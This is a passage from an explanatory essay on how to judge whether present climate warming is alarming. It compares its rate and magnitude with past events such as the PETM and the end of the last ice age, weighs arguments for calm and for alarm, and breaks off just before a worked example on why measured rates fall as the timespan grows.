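# Rate, Magnitude and Baseline: How to Judge Whether a Present Environmental Change Is Alarming

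## The problem: one record, two impressions

To judge whether an environmental change is alarming, scientists compare its size and speed with those of past changes, whether in temperature, carbon dioxide or the number of species that die out. For the present climate, the two comparisons give different impressions. The current warming looks modest in size because the Earth has gone through much larger ones, but it is faster than almost every warming that anyone has measured in the geological past. Two people can therefore read the same record correctly, and one can feel reassured by the size of the warming while the other is frightened by its speed.

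The last few thousand years show the problem on a small scale. Kaufman, McKay and colleagues (2020), in *Holocene global mean surface temperature, a multi-method reconstruction approach*, combined hundreds of natural temperature records from around the world to estimate the global average through the Holocene, the mild 11,700 years since the last ice age in which people took up farming and built cities. On their central estimate, the warmest two centuries came about 6,500 years ago and were 0.7 °C warmer than the nineteenth century. The world then cooled by an average of 0.08 °C per thousand years, or roughly half a degree in total by the 1800s. *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, puts warming between 1970 and 2015 at just under 0.2 °C per decade, and faster since. Even at the earlier pace, about twenty-five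 years of warming would offset nearly six thousand years of cooling.

The cooling is the less certain half of this. The warm peak was plausibly 0.3 to 1.8 °C above the nineteenth century, and the high end comes mostly from one of the five statistical methods that Kaufman and colleagues tried. Climate models mostly simulate a slow warming over the same millennia. *Revisiting the Holocene global temperature conundrum*, a review by Darrell Kaufman and Ellie Broadman, favours a mild early peak but does not claim to have settled the matter. The puzzle remains whether the temperature rose or fell, because the change over those 6,500 years was gradual and probably smaller than 1 °C, according to *Before global warming, was the Earth cooling down or heating up?*, Northern Arizona University's summary of the review.

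### Five terms

Much of the confusion comes from people quoting one of these quantities without the others.

- Magnitude is the total size of a change between two dates. By the figures in MIT's *Has Earth’s climate ever changed as fast as it is today?* (2026), the world warmed by about 5.5 °C as the last ice age ended.
- Timespan is the length of time over which someone measures the change. For that warming it was about 7,000 years.
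- Rate is magnitude divided by timespan. Here it comes to about 0.08 °C per century.
- A baseline is the past period or state against which someone compares a present value. The years 2011 to 2019 were about 1 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but only about 0.3 °C warmer than the Holocene's warmest two centuries.
- A base rate is how often a change of a given size over a given timespan occurred in a stated stretch of the past. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that no other fifty-year period in at least the last 2,000 years had warmed as fast as the latest one. Over that stretch, then, the base rate of such a half-century was zero until the present case.

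### Why old records blur

Thermometers have covered the globe only since about 1850. For earlier periods, scientists infer temperature from a proxy, a natural record whose makeup depends on how warm it was when the record formed. One example is the shells of foraminifera, plankton about the size of a grain of sand. When foraminifera die, their shells sink and build up in layers on the sea floor. The warmer the water they grew in, the more magnesium the shells contain. A researcher drills a core out of the seabed, measures the ratio of magnesium to calcium in the shells from one layer, converts that ratio into a temperature, and works out the layer's age.

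Each step adds error. Kaufman and colleagues estimate that a single proxy temperature typically has an uncertainty of about ±1.7 °C, more than three times the total cooling they were trying to detect. They could detect it only because they averaged hundreds of records.

Older records also tend to preserve less detail. Tree rings and corals mark single years. So do ice cores near the top, but deeper down the weight of the ice presses the yearly layers too thin to tell apart. The records behind the Holocene reconstruction have on average one sample every 164 years, even though its compilers chose them partly for their fine detail. Radiocarbon dating doesn't work beyond about 50,000 years. The best substitute is to match layers to the slow cycles in the Earth's orbit, but Kemp, Eichenseer and Kiessling (2015), in *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological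 record*, judge that this method probably cannot time anything to better than a thousand years.

Some of the blur comes from averaging, because a sample that holds two centuries of mud gives one temperature for the whole period. Burrowing animals add to the blur by stirring the top of the sediment, which mixes shells from different centuries. Dating errors also flatten the peaks when researchers combine records. If two lakes were warm in the same century but the dates for one are off by two hundred years, their average will have two low bumps instead of one tall one.

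Kaufman and colleagues' proxy reconstruction shows only minor warming in the twentieth century, although thermometers clearly recorded the warming. They attribute the weak signal to the smoothing and to the difficulty of recovering the watery top few centimetres of a lake or sea core, which leaves few samples from the later decades of the century. A fast pulse of warming thousands of years ago could have left an equally faint trace if it ended soon enough.

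### The reference changes

A handful of changes come up again and again in arguments about whether today's warming is exceptional.

| Change | Magnitude | Timespan | Simple rate (°C per century) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permian-Triassic warming, about 252 million years ago | about 10 °C | about 60,000 years | 0.017 | single sites, tropical seas |
| Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago | about 6 °C | 5,000 to 20,000 years | 0.03 to 0.12 | global, surface ocean |
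| End of the last ice age | about 5.5 °C | about 7,000 years | 0.08 | global |
| Holocene cooling | about 0.5 °C | about 6,000 years | 0.008 | global |
| Last 150 years | several measured changes | each under 150 years | 1.2 (0.012 °C a year) | global, thermometers |
| 1970 to 2015 | just under 0.9 °C | 45 years | just under 2 | global, thermometers |

The figures for the two oldest events and for the last 150 years come from Kemp and colleagues. Their 0.012 °C a year is an average of nine recent rates, each over a span shorter than 150 years, so multiplying it by 150 overstates the total warming. The result is 1.8 °C, well above the roughly 1 °C that the world had warmed by the 2010s.

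The Permian-Triassic warming accompanied the largest mass extinction known. Huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia released greenhouse gases, and *Six-fold increase of atmospheric pCO2 during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* estimates that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose about sixfold in some 75,000 years. No direct measurement of global temperature exists for that time. The estimates come from fossils at particular sites, nearly all of them near the equator, and they differ from site to site. Bagherpour, Ardakani and colleagues (2026), in *Habitability at the edge of the redox boundary*, cite a rise from 21 to 36 °C in China, and one from 25 to 35 °C in central Iran over at most about 37,000 years. The Iranian numbers alone would raise the simple rate from 0.017 to at least 0.027 °C per century.

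The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, or PETM, was a period of global warming that followed a massive release of carbon into the air and sea. Estimates of how much the planet warmed agree fairly well. *Astrochronology of the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum on the Atlantic Coastal Plain* (Li, Bralower and colleagues, 2022) gives 4 to 5 °C, and *Constraints on the onset duration of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Kirtland Turner, 2018) gives 5 to 7 °C. The speed of the warming is much less certain. Kirtland Turner thinks we can say from direct dating only that the onset took somewhere between a geological instant and 50,000 years.

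The reasons are those given above, but they are more severe here. The acidified ocean dissolved shells on the sea floor, so at many sites the crucial layer is thin or absent, and a researcher who assumes that mud settled at a constant rate will misjudge the time. Mixing and sparse sampling can also make a slow event look sudden. Kirtland Turner describes a simulation of one much-studied Antarctic core, with only five shells tested per sample, in which a 3,000-year onset looked instantaneous more often than not. One group counted paired layers in an American core as years and concluded that the whole onset took thirteen years. Li and colleagues reject that figure, partly because drilling can fracture the sediment and force mud into the cracks, creating layers that were not there before. They estimate about 6,000 years, based on orbital cycles in a Maryland core.

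Some records preserve finer detail. Nelissen, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, studied sediment from off Norway that still has its yearly layers from the start of the PETM, 56 million years ago. They put the length of the onset at 1,000 to 5,000 years. If all 6 °C of warming took only 1,000 years, the simple rate would be 0.6 °C per century, half the average for the last 150 years. That assumption is generous, because most of these dates are for the carbon release, which researchers recognise by a sharp drop in the heavy isotope carbon-13, and not for the warming.

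The last column of the table matters as much as the numbers, because temperature can swing far more in a single place than across the planet. A shift in winds or currents moves heat from one region to another without adding any. A chart in *Comparison of the Rates and Magnitudes of Possible Future Climate Change* (Overpeck, 2002) puts the warming since the depth of the last ice age at about 5 °C for a hemisphere and more than 10 °C for some regions. It also shows one region warming by 5 °C in under fifty years as the ice age ended. Similar bursts of warming happened repeatedly in the North Atlantic during the ice age, and they are the usual counterexample to the claim that no past change was as fast as today's. The IPCC's *Is the Current Climate Change Unusual Compared to Earlier Changes* (2007) argues that these bursts probably came from changes in how the ocean carried heat, which would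 hardly have affected the global average.

Even between global figures, simple rates are only a rough guide, because a measured rate tends to be lower the longer the span it covers. The modern rate also depends on the period chosen. David McGee, who studies past climates at MIT, says that modern warming is about ten times as fast as the warming out of the last ice age. The ratio is about nine with Kemp and colleagues' figure for the surface ocean (0.35 °C in fifty years), fifteen with their 150-year average, and nearly twenty-five with the rate from 1970 to 2015.

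### Unusual, harmful, lasting

Even if all these numbers were exact, people could still disagree about whether today's warming is alarming, because the word combines the questions of whether the change is unusual, whether it does harm, and whether it will last.

Whether a change is unusual depends on what we measure and how far back we look. In 2007, the IPCC called the climate's warmth at the time unusual compared with the past few thousand years, but not compared with millions of years, over which the slow movement of the continents changes the climate. It called the speed of the warming very unusual.

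How often a change has happened does not determine how harmful it is. Ice ages have come about every 100,000 years over the last million, so another one would be ordinary, but the last one put roughly a mile of ice over Boston. Much of the quarrel over climate comes from people who decide how unusual a change is and then assume they also know how harmful it is. In the fossil record, harm is only loosely tied to temperature and also depends on which organisms undergo the change. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80 to 90% of marine animal species died out at the Permian-Triassic boundary. In the PETM, 30 to 50% of the foraminifera species living on the deep-sea floor disappeared, while on land, under the same global warming, mammals became smaller and comparatively few species went extinct.

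A change can be unusual and harmful yet pass quickly. In 2024 the global temperature was more than 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial level, partly because of El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the tropical Pacific that fades within a year or two. Foster and Rahmstorf point out in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* that this is why a breach of the Paris climate agreement's 1.5 °C limit means a twenty-year average above that level, not one hot year. The underlying warming is more lasting, since they expect it to stop at about the time carbon dioxide emissions reach zero but say it "can hardly be reversed".

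The PETM suggests how long the effects of a large carbon release can last. By the estimates that Nelissen and colleagues use, the disturbed state persisted for 100,000 to 170,000 years after the onset, and recovery took another 50,000 to 135,000. Pollen and spores in the Norwegian layers they studied show that ferns replaced conifer forest on the nearby land at most 300 years after the first sign of the carbon release. Ferns dominated for thousands of years, and conifer forest returned only in the later stages of the event.

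## The case for calm: the Earth has seen larger changes

The conifers did come back, though, and the case for calm starts from facts like that one. The Earth has been much hotter than it is now and stayed full of life. According to MIT, alligators once lived in the Arctic and forests grew near the South Pole. David McGee adds that the planet's average temperature has changed by roughly 17 to 22 °C within the last 45 million years, only 1% of its history. A warming of a degree or two looks small beside that range.

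The best evidence for this view is a temperature curve that two Smithsonian palaeontologists originally wanted for an exhibition they were planning in 2018, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In a landmark study, scientists determine how the planet's temperature has changed*. Judd, Tierney and colleagues (2024) published the curve in *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature*. They divided those 485 million years into 85 slices, took 80 climate-model simulations for each slice, and predicted the fossil chemistry each simulation would produce. They then adjusted the simulated climates to better match the chemistry of the real fossils, giving less weight to doubtful measurements.

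Judd and colleagues found that the global average temperature has ranged from 11 to 36 °C over the last half-billion years, with a mean of 24 °C. Just before industrialisation it was about 14 °C. The climate has been in their coldest category, 11 to 18 °C, for only 13% of that time, and it is in that category now. Arthur Berman, a petroleum geologist, writes in *A Deep Time Perspective on Climate Change* that the Earth was in "a hothouse state for nearly 60%" of the period. That is too high, because Judd and colleagues' two warmest categories together cover 41%. But he is right that today's climate is cold by the standards of the period.

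### What follows from survival

Set out as premises, the argument is short.

- The Earth has been much hotter than it is now.
- Life survived.
- So the present change is tolerable.

Both premises are true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on who has to tolerate the change. If it means that the planet and life in general will persist, the argument is very strong. Judd and colleagues asked whether any place was habitable in the hottest climates, since most present-day organisms can't cope above 35 to 40 °C and leaves suffer permanent damage above about 50 °C. They used a detailed map of the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, when the world averaged about 34 °C. On that map, the warmest month averages more than 45 °C across large parts of the continents, but only a few isolated areas stay dangerously hot all year. Rainy regions such as India and north-western South America were milder,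 and many species lived there. They conclude that large areas probably remained where ecosystems could thrive.

The same map is much less comforting about people. A monthly average of 45 °C includes the nights as well as the days. Nobody expects fossil fuels to take the world to 34 °C, but the example shows that "life thrived" is little assurance that any particular creature, or today's species in general, would do well. Life also survived the Permian-Triassic extinction, so judging a change only by whether life survives would make even that event tolerable.

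Defenders of climate science often reply instead that today's change has no precedent. Aja Watkins, a philosopher of science, thinks this is risky. In *Is Contemporary Climate Change Really Unprecedented?* she points out that the Earth's history is long enough to contain something fairly similar, and that finding a precedent would undermine the argument. She prefers two replies that don't depend on the present being unique: any such episode would have been very bad for whatever was alive at the time, and none like the current one has happened since our species evolved.

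One part of the case for calm still holds, which is that no single temperature is the correct one for the Earth. Even the online magazine Grist, in a guide to arguing with sceptics, accepts that there may be no meaningful optimum and that a world without ice caps might be as good as ours. Grist objects instead to the speed of the change.

### The Energy Department on seawater

The most prominent recent use of the argument from precedent is in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which the US Department of Energy (2025) released in July 2025. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose the five researchers who wrote it. The argument appears in the pages on the ocean. Most of the report doesn't rely on the deep past, and the main findings listed on the department's *Climate* page concern economic damage, American weather records and how little US policy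 alone could change.

Seawater absorbs part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, which lowers its pH and makes it more acidic. A pH of 7 is neutral, and the sea is now slightly above 8. The DOE report objects to the phrase "ocean acidification" on the grounds that the sea is expected to stay alkaline. Even if the sea did become acidic, the report argues, this would not be new to ocean life, which scientists believe began in water with a pH of 6.5 to 7.0. The report says that "much of it evolved when the oceans were acidic relative to the present". A critical blog post, *The DOE Report on Ocean Acidification* (2025), reprints the passage.

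*Factcheck* (Tandon, Hickman and colleagues, 2025), published on the website Carbon Brief, collects scientists' responses to the report. One of them, the climate scientist John Kennedy, looked up the modelling study behind the report's pH figures. In that model, the sea had a pH of 6.6 four billion years ago, 7.0 about 2.5 billion years ago and 7.9 by about 540 million years ago, around when animals became abundant. The acidic seas therefore contained only microbes. The report is partly right, because animals did spread in water somewhat less alkaline than today's, but that water was never acidic.

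Kennedy also objects to the form of the argument. Life evolved when the air held hardly any oxygen, too, but we would die in that air. An ancestor's survival in some condition shows that life can adapt to it, but not that creatures adapted to something else can return to it within a century or two. Kennedy doubts the report's more recent comparison too, a pH of 7.4 to 7.5 some 20,000 years ago. That estimate comes from corals about 750 metres down, so it applies to deep water rather than the surface, and its margin of error runs from below 7.4 to above 7.6.

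The five have not answered as a group. One of them, McKitrick (2026), explains in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that the text was a draft, that two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the panel, and that a court order now bars the panel from revising the report or responding to comments. He says the five relied on mainstream research and wanted to broaden the discussion. This defends the report's purpose but does not address its reasoning about seawater. The report also makes a separate argument, that rising carbon dioxide is a rescue from a long decline.

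### The missing premise

Kennedy's oxygen example is a parallel argument, which keeps the form of the original argument but changes the subject to test whether the conclusion becomes absurd. Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead (2018), in *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors*, apply this method to the familiar claim that the climate has changed before. In the version they analyse, which is about cause, an earlier change in climate was not the result of human activity and the climate is changing now, so human activity is not causing the present change. In their parallel, an earlier swan's death was not the result of human activity and this swan is dying, so human activity is not killing this swan.

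Cook and colleagues repair the argument by adding its unstated premise, that a factor which played no part in earlier cases will play none in later ones. Hardly anyone will accept that premise once it is stated. Weakening the conclusion to "human activity may not be the cause" would also repair the argument, but it would then no longer contradict climate science.

Cook and colleagues also object that the argument uses "climate change" in two senses, because the present change is much faster than the earlier ones. They correct this by adding the premise that the climate is changing faster than natural processes can explain, and the conclusion then becomes that human activity is needed to explain the warming. But the new premise already contains that conclusion, and only climate research can establish whether the premise is true.

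Their method also applies to harm. The argument "Life survived earlier warmings, so this one is tolerable" depends on the premise that whatever life as a whole survives is tolerable for those alive at the time. London has survived plague, fire and bombing, but it doesn't follow that the plague was tolerable for Londoners.

### Precedent as evidence

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and still have a good reply. Cook and colleagues address only arguments meant to be conclusive. They set aside arguments that make a conclusion more or less probable, remarking that such a claim has already failed to refute human-caused warming. But how bad things will get is a question of probability, and a past case can make an outcome much less likely without ruling it out.

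Life survived the hot periods of the Earth's past. If a few more degrees of warming could set off feedbacks that leave a planet on which nothing can live, those periods should have ended that way too. Such an outcome is therefore very improbable, at least for temperatures that the Earth has already reached.

John Halstead, who wrote a report on climate change as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), makes the careful version of this argument. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* calls his the most detailed report on the subject and says that 19 experts vetted it. He notes that the world has several times been at least 17 °C warmer than now without a runaway feedback that killed everything. By his estimate, burning all recoverable fossil fuel would most likely warm the world by 7 °C, with a one in six chance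 of more than 9.5 °C. That would be terrible, but the Earth has been hotter. A true runaway would need carbon dioxide above 3,000 parts per million at the very least, and the level today is roughly 430. Halstead also finds that neither great heat nor fast warming has coincided with ecological disaster since the Cretaceous period began, 145 million years ago. That period includes the last great mass extinction, 66 million years ago, which most researchers blame on an asteroid. He could not get his estimate of the risk of human extinction from the direct effects of warming above 1 in 100,000.

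The strength of this argument depends partly on the choice of 145 million years. Before then, as Halstead says, climate change was linked to ecological disaster, and the Permian-Triassic extinction is the worst example. He discusses the theory that the geography and ecology of that earlier world made it fragile in ways that ours is not. The theory may be right, but the reassurance depends on it. Even within the past 145 million years, the Paleocene-Eocene warming wiped out many of the foraminifera species on the deep-sea floor.

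Life's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because of a selection effect. Anyone who can ask whether life always survives must have an unbroken line of ancestors, so they will find that it always has, however close it came to dying out. This is less of a problem for Halstead's argument, because he can also point to the mild losses in most of the later hot periods, and people could just as well exist if those losses had been severe.

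The largest gap in this evidence is that no earlier warming happened in a world with farms, cities and armies. We can learn from the past whether heat alone would kill everyone, but not whether failed harvests would lead to war. Halstead therefore has to model such indirect effects from his own judgements. His best guess for the risk is again about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000.

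Halstead still expects warming to do harm, especially to poor countries, through floods, drought and heat, and he thinks richer countries have a clear duty to cut emissions. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority), has complained that Halstead and like-minded writers leave readers with a "rosy picture of the climate crisis". A reader replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Climate Change* (2022) that Torres's own sources contradict this. Halstead's report supports the reader, because he distinguishes the small risk of extinction from the large expected damage.

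### One graph for both sides

Judd and colleagues' temperature curve can be used to argue for either calm or alarm. It supports calm because the Earth was much warmer than it is now for most of the period it covers. But when the University of Arizona (2024), where co-author Tierney works, announced the curve, it said that although the Earth has been warmer, people and animals cannot adapt fast enough to today's change.

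The curve is too coarse to compare the speed of modern warming with that of past changes. Its 85 slices average 5.7 million years each. Even the last one, which covers the 11,700 years of the Holocene, would hide a sudden warming, because an extra degree lasting a century would raise the slice's average by less than 0.01 °C. NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, notes on its version of the graph that modern warming has minimal effect on the final point. Someone who sees nothing unusual at the right-hand edge has therefore learned nothing about the last 150 years, and the curve can't show that today's speed is unique either.

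Over the whole record, each doubling of carbon dioxide goes with about 8 °C of warming, which complicates the case for calm. That figure includes slow responses such as the growth and melting of ice sheets, so it isn't comparable with the 2 to 5 °C that the IPCC gives for the usual, faster response. Still, the large past swings that make today's warming look small are evidence that the climate responds strongly to the gas we are adding.

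A sceptic can point to the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs. Judd and colleagues found no discernible relationship between temperature and carbon dioxide in that era, although it includes the hottest interval in their record. They can't yet say whether the two were really unrelated then or whether the evidence for past carbon dioxide is faulty. Over the last 66 million years, for which they have the most data on both, the correlation is 0.97.

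## The case for alarm: the speed, and the conditions we are used to

People who find the present warming alarming rarely dispute that the Earth has been much hotter. They worry that the climate is changing too fast for living things and societies to keep up, and that it is now leaving the narrow range in which farming, cities and today's ecosystems all took shape. Most writers use both arguments at once, and it's easy to miss that either could be true without the other.

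In the newspaper article *Yes, there was global warming in prehistoric times*, the climate scientist Michael Mann argues from both the speed of the change and the conditions we are used to. He writes that the danger is less the amount of carbon dioxide or the temperature than "the unprecedented rate at which we are increasing carbon pollution" and the resulting rate of warming. He also writes that people built the infrastructure on which 8 billion of us depend around a climate that had been stable for thousands of years. That infrastructure relies on the climate staying close to those conditions, "or at least changing slowly enough" for us to adapt.

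### Too fast to keep up

When the climate changes, a population can move, evolve or change its behaviour, but there is a limit to how fast it can do each of these. If the climate changes faster than the population can respond, the population falls further behind every year.

In a 2013 review in Science, the Stanford scientists Noah Diffenbaugh and Chris Field expressed warming as a velocity. For each place, they looked for the nearest spot that will have the same annual temperature late this century as the first place has now, and calculated how far a species would have to travel each year to get there. Species around the world would have to move towards the poles or uphill by at least a kilometre a year, according to Stanford's summary, *Climate change occurring 10 times faster than at any time* (2013). Field gave a lower figure of about a yard a day, or a third of a kilometre a year, in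 Scientific American's *Today's Climate Change Proves Much Faster Than Changes in Past*. Pollen records show that the fastest-moving trees of the past spread tens of metres a year. Even on Field's lower figure, a forest that spreads 50 metres a year would be nearly 30 kilometres behind after a century.

The review became famous for a different claim. "The planet has not experienced changes this rapid in 65 million years," Field said. He estimated that warming of 1.5 °C over the coming century would be about ten times as fast as any change in that time, and that warming of 5 °C would be 50 to 100 times as fast. He called the numbers imprecise because the comparison was with a time 55 million years ago. They are also not quite consistent with each other, since the second rate is five to ten times the first, but 5 °C is only about three times 1.5 °C. Whether a modern century can fairly be compared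 with rates estimated from rocks is still in dispute.

The argument from speed doesn't depend on whether today's change is the fastest on record. If maples can spread only tens of metres a year, a climate zone that moves hundreds of metres a year will leave them behind, whether or not zones moved just as fast in some century of the Eocene.

The argument from speed is stronger for trees than for people. As Field says, farmers can change where they grow a crop, which a butterfly or a maple can't do. He thinks the pace of warming determines how soon cities need to build flood defences and different kinds of structures. How quickly a city can do that depends largely on money and planning, so there is no fixed rate of adaptation to compare with the rate of warming.

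Mann illustrates the danger of rapid warming with the end of the last ice age, when North America lost its mammoths, mastodons and giant ground sloths as the climate warmed at what he estimates was a tenth of today's pace. But he adds that overhunting helped to kill them. Woolly mammoths had also survived the end of an earlier ice age, so it is hard to blame the speed of the warming alone.

### The climate that farming grew up in

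The second argument starts with David McGee's point, on MIT's climate podcast, that people took up farming, formed complex societies and greatly increased in number during the last 10,000 years, when global temperatures were stable. He thinks the timing is "more than a coincidence".

Anyone who accepts this can agree with all of Judd and colleagues' temperature curve and still be alarmed. People have grown wheat and run ports only in the most recent of its climates, so the rest of the curve is irrelevant to that concern.

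The best-known scientific use of this idea is the planetary boundaries framework, which a group led by Johan Rockström proposed in 2009. It names nine processes that human activity disturbs, among them climate, fresh water and forest loss, and sets a limit for each that should keep the planet in a state like the Holocene. In *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) explain that the framework uses the Holocene because it is "the only Earth system state civilizations have historically known" and because it was steady. They write that from about 9,000 years ago until the Industrial Revolution, the global average temperature varied by only ±0.5 °C, and the yearly growth of land plants by about 2%.

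Carbon dioxide was at 280 parts per million (ppm) in the Holocene. The climate boundary is 350 ppm, which corresponds to about 1 °C of warming, and the high-risk zone starts at 450 ppm, or about 2 °C. Richardson and colleagues deliberately set this boundary, like most of the others, outside the Holocene range because they think the planet can absorb some disturbance. Crossing a boundary doesn't mean that anything collapses. Richardson compares it to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The latest annual update came out in September 2026. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has reached 426 ppm.

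A standard based on past conditions is only as reliable as our knowledge of them. Kaufman and colleagues' central estimate of the Holocene's warm peak is consistent with a band of ±0.5 °C, which the world has now left. But if the top of their plausible range were right, early farmers would have lived in a world at least as warm as that of 2024. The top of the range is less likely, so it offers little reassurance, though it does make the edge of the band less certain than ±0.5 °C suggests.

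The boundary for ocean acidification shows how much can depend on the baseline. Scientists track acidification by how readily aragonite, the mineral in corals and many shells, can form in seawater, and they set the limit at 80% of the pre-industrial value. In 2023 the ocean was just on the safe side, at 2.8 against a limit of 2.75. Researchers then revised their estimate of the pre-industrial value upwards, which raised the limit to 2.86. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) put the ocean at 2.84 and declared the boundary breached, the seventh of the nine boundaries to be crossed. The ocean would still have been on the safe side of the old limit, so the verdict changed because the baseline did. The new estimate may well be better, and the sea is acidifying whichever one we use.

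### Where the two arguments disagree

If the world warmed by 5 °C over the next 5,000 years, the rate would be 0.1 °C per century, about a twentieth of the rate from 1970 to 2015 and close to the rate at which the last ice age ended. Many forests could shift their ranges as the climate changed, and people would rebuild their cities many times over that period anyway. Someone who worries only about speed would have little reason for alarm, but someone who worries about leaving the Holocene range would still have strong reason, because the world would end up almost as much warmer than it is now as it was colder during the ice age.

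Suppose the pre-industrial world had warmed by 0.5 °C in ten years and then stopped. The rate would be 5 °C per century, more than twice that of 1970 to 2015, but the temperature would stay within the Holocene band. This warming would be alarming by the argument from speed, but not by the argument from adapted conditions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines caused a similar change in the other direction, cooling the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

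The difference between the two arguments would matter in practice if emissions fell to zero and the temperature settled at, say, 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. Species would still be catching up for a long time, but the argument from speed would weaken every year, while the argument from adapted conditions would stay as strong as when the warming stopped. If somebody then cooled the planet back to its nineteenth-century temperature within a decade, the argument from speed would become strong again and the argument from adapted conditions would weaken.

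Today's warming is fast and, on the central estimates, has already taken temperatures outside the range we are used to, so most people never have to choose between the argument about speed and the argument about familiar conditions.

### Greenland's sudden warmings

The best objection to the argument from speed comes from the last ice age. Greenland ice cores record bursts of extreme warming around the North Atlantic, called Dansgaard-Oeschger events, that took only decades. The one on Overpeck's chart warmed the region by 5 °C in under fifty years, at least five times as fast as the globe warmed from 1970 to 2015. Hof, Levinsky and colleagues (2011) argue in *Rethinking species’ ability to cope with rapid climate change* that some ice-age changes took just a few years and may have been faster than today's, yet researchers have documented relatively few extinctions across whole continents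 from those periods. Perhaps species cope with rapid change better than Diffenbaugh and Field's velocities suggest.

The usual reply is that these events were regional. Vince Cooper, who studies past climates at MIT, says that their effects could be far-reaching but that the warming wasn't global, as today's is. If a region the size of Europe, about 2% of the Earth's surface, warms by 5 °C and nothing else changes, the global average rises by only 0.1 °C. If an ocean current brought the heat from elsewhere, the average may hardly change.

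This is a good answer to the claim that the whole planet has warmed this fast before. It is a much weaker answer to Hof and colleagues, because a spruce responds to its local climate, not the global average. The MIT podcast says that our nomadic ancestors in the ice age never faced warming at today's speed, but this too is true only of the global average. Hunters in western Europe lived through faster local changes than ours, though they had no cities to rebuild.

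There are better replies to Hof and colleagues. When only one region changes, animals can retreat to unchanged regions and return later, and people can buy grain from them. Warming of the whole planet leaves fewer such regions. Diffenbaugh also points to pressures absent in the deep past, such as cities and pollution. He and Field describe a landscape that people have cut into fragments. A plant that once spread across open country now has to get past farmland. Counting extinctions across whole continents also misses species that lost most of their range but survived in a corner of it, and many small organisms that leave few fossils.

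I expect these replies to persuade most ecologists that the danger is real, but they change the argument. The original claim was that species cannot cope with warming this fast, which the ice-age record makes doubtful. The new claim is that many species cannot cope with warming this fast when it happens everywhere at once, across land full of fields and roads. That is plausible, but we have no past event to test it against.

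### Why the Holocene?

Critics of the planetary boundaries object instead that nothing makes the Holocene the right standard. *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist, 2012), a review for the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argues that the framework presupposes that the Holocene is "the most desirable state of the environment for human welfare". The Oxford Martin School's *Planetary boundaries as millenarian prophesies* adds that if the limits rest on a value judgement, we should weigh them against other things we want instead of treating them as non-negotiable. Weinkle, in the Breakthrough Journal, calls the framework "inherently arbitrary".

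The blog Earthbound Report (2013) answers that the framework does presuppose this, and rightly, because no civilisation existed before the Holocene. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* makes a similar point, that we have no evidence of any other state supporting the world as we know it. This is a good reason for caution, but a single case shows only that a Holocene climate is good enough for civilisation, not whether a slightly warmer one would be worse.

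Some researchers instead give a physical reason for choosing the Holocene as the baseline. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* pictures the planet as a ball at the bottom of a deep cup. Volcanic eruptions and other ordinary shocks rock the ball but don't knock it out, whereas human pressure is making the cup shallower, so the ball could roll over the lip into a much hotter state. If that is right, the Holocene is a stable state and the choice isn't arbitrary. But Richardson and colleagues concede that no theory can yet identify the point at which the risk of losing that state becomes very high. McGee also says that without human influence the world would eventually have gone back into an ice age, so Holocene conditions would not have lasted indefinitely.

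I find a more modest defence more convincing, and Mann's remark about infrastructure already implies it. The Holocene matters because we put our ports, fields and borders where they suit it, whether or not it is the best climate. Which side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary too, but changing sides without warning would be dangerous. On this view, people whose societies had developed in a climate 2 °C warmer would be right to fear 2 °C of cooling. But people can move ports and fields if they have enough time, so much of this argument is about speed. The rest concerns harms that no amount of time would fix, such as places becoming too hot to work in or the sea covering land.

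Some supporters of the framework already accept a looser standard. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* expresses hope for a stable planet that is safe for people, "albeit a warmer state than the Holocene".

The Holocene standard looks weakest for fertiliser. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Planetary Boundaries* objects that the framework counts every environmental change as a loss and never as a gain, such as more food, and that it treats fertiliser as a problem of excess when farmers in a country like Rwanda have too little. The Holocene value for nitrogen deliberately added to land is zero, the boundary is 62 million tonnes a year, and the 2025 figure was 165 million. Much of the excess pollutes rivers and coasts, but a large part of the world's 8 billion people eat food grown with added nitrogen, and nobody proposes going back to zero.

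## Can today's speed be compared with speeds read from rocks and ice?

Whichever past climate we take as the standard, judging a present change by its speed requires a past speed for comparison. Popular comparisons, such as Field's estimate that this century's warming will be about ten times as fast as any in 65 million years, mostly use past speeds calculated by dividing an ancient change by the thousands of years it took. But a rate measured over a long timespan is nearly always lower than one measured over a short timespan, even when both come from the same place and the same years, so giving both speeds in degrees per century does not by itself make the comparison fair.

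### Why a rate falls as the timespan grows

Someone measures the temperature of a hypothetical lake perfectly, once a century for eight centuries. The nine readings, in degrees above the first, are 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.9, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A researcher with all nine can calculate the change in each century, while a researcher with only the first and last can calculate one change over 800 years. The table gives the average rate each would find, along with two cases in between. It counts a cooling of half a degree the same as a warming of half a degree.

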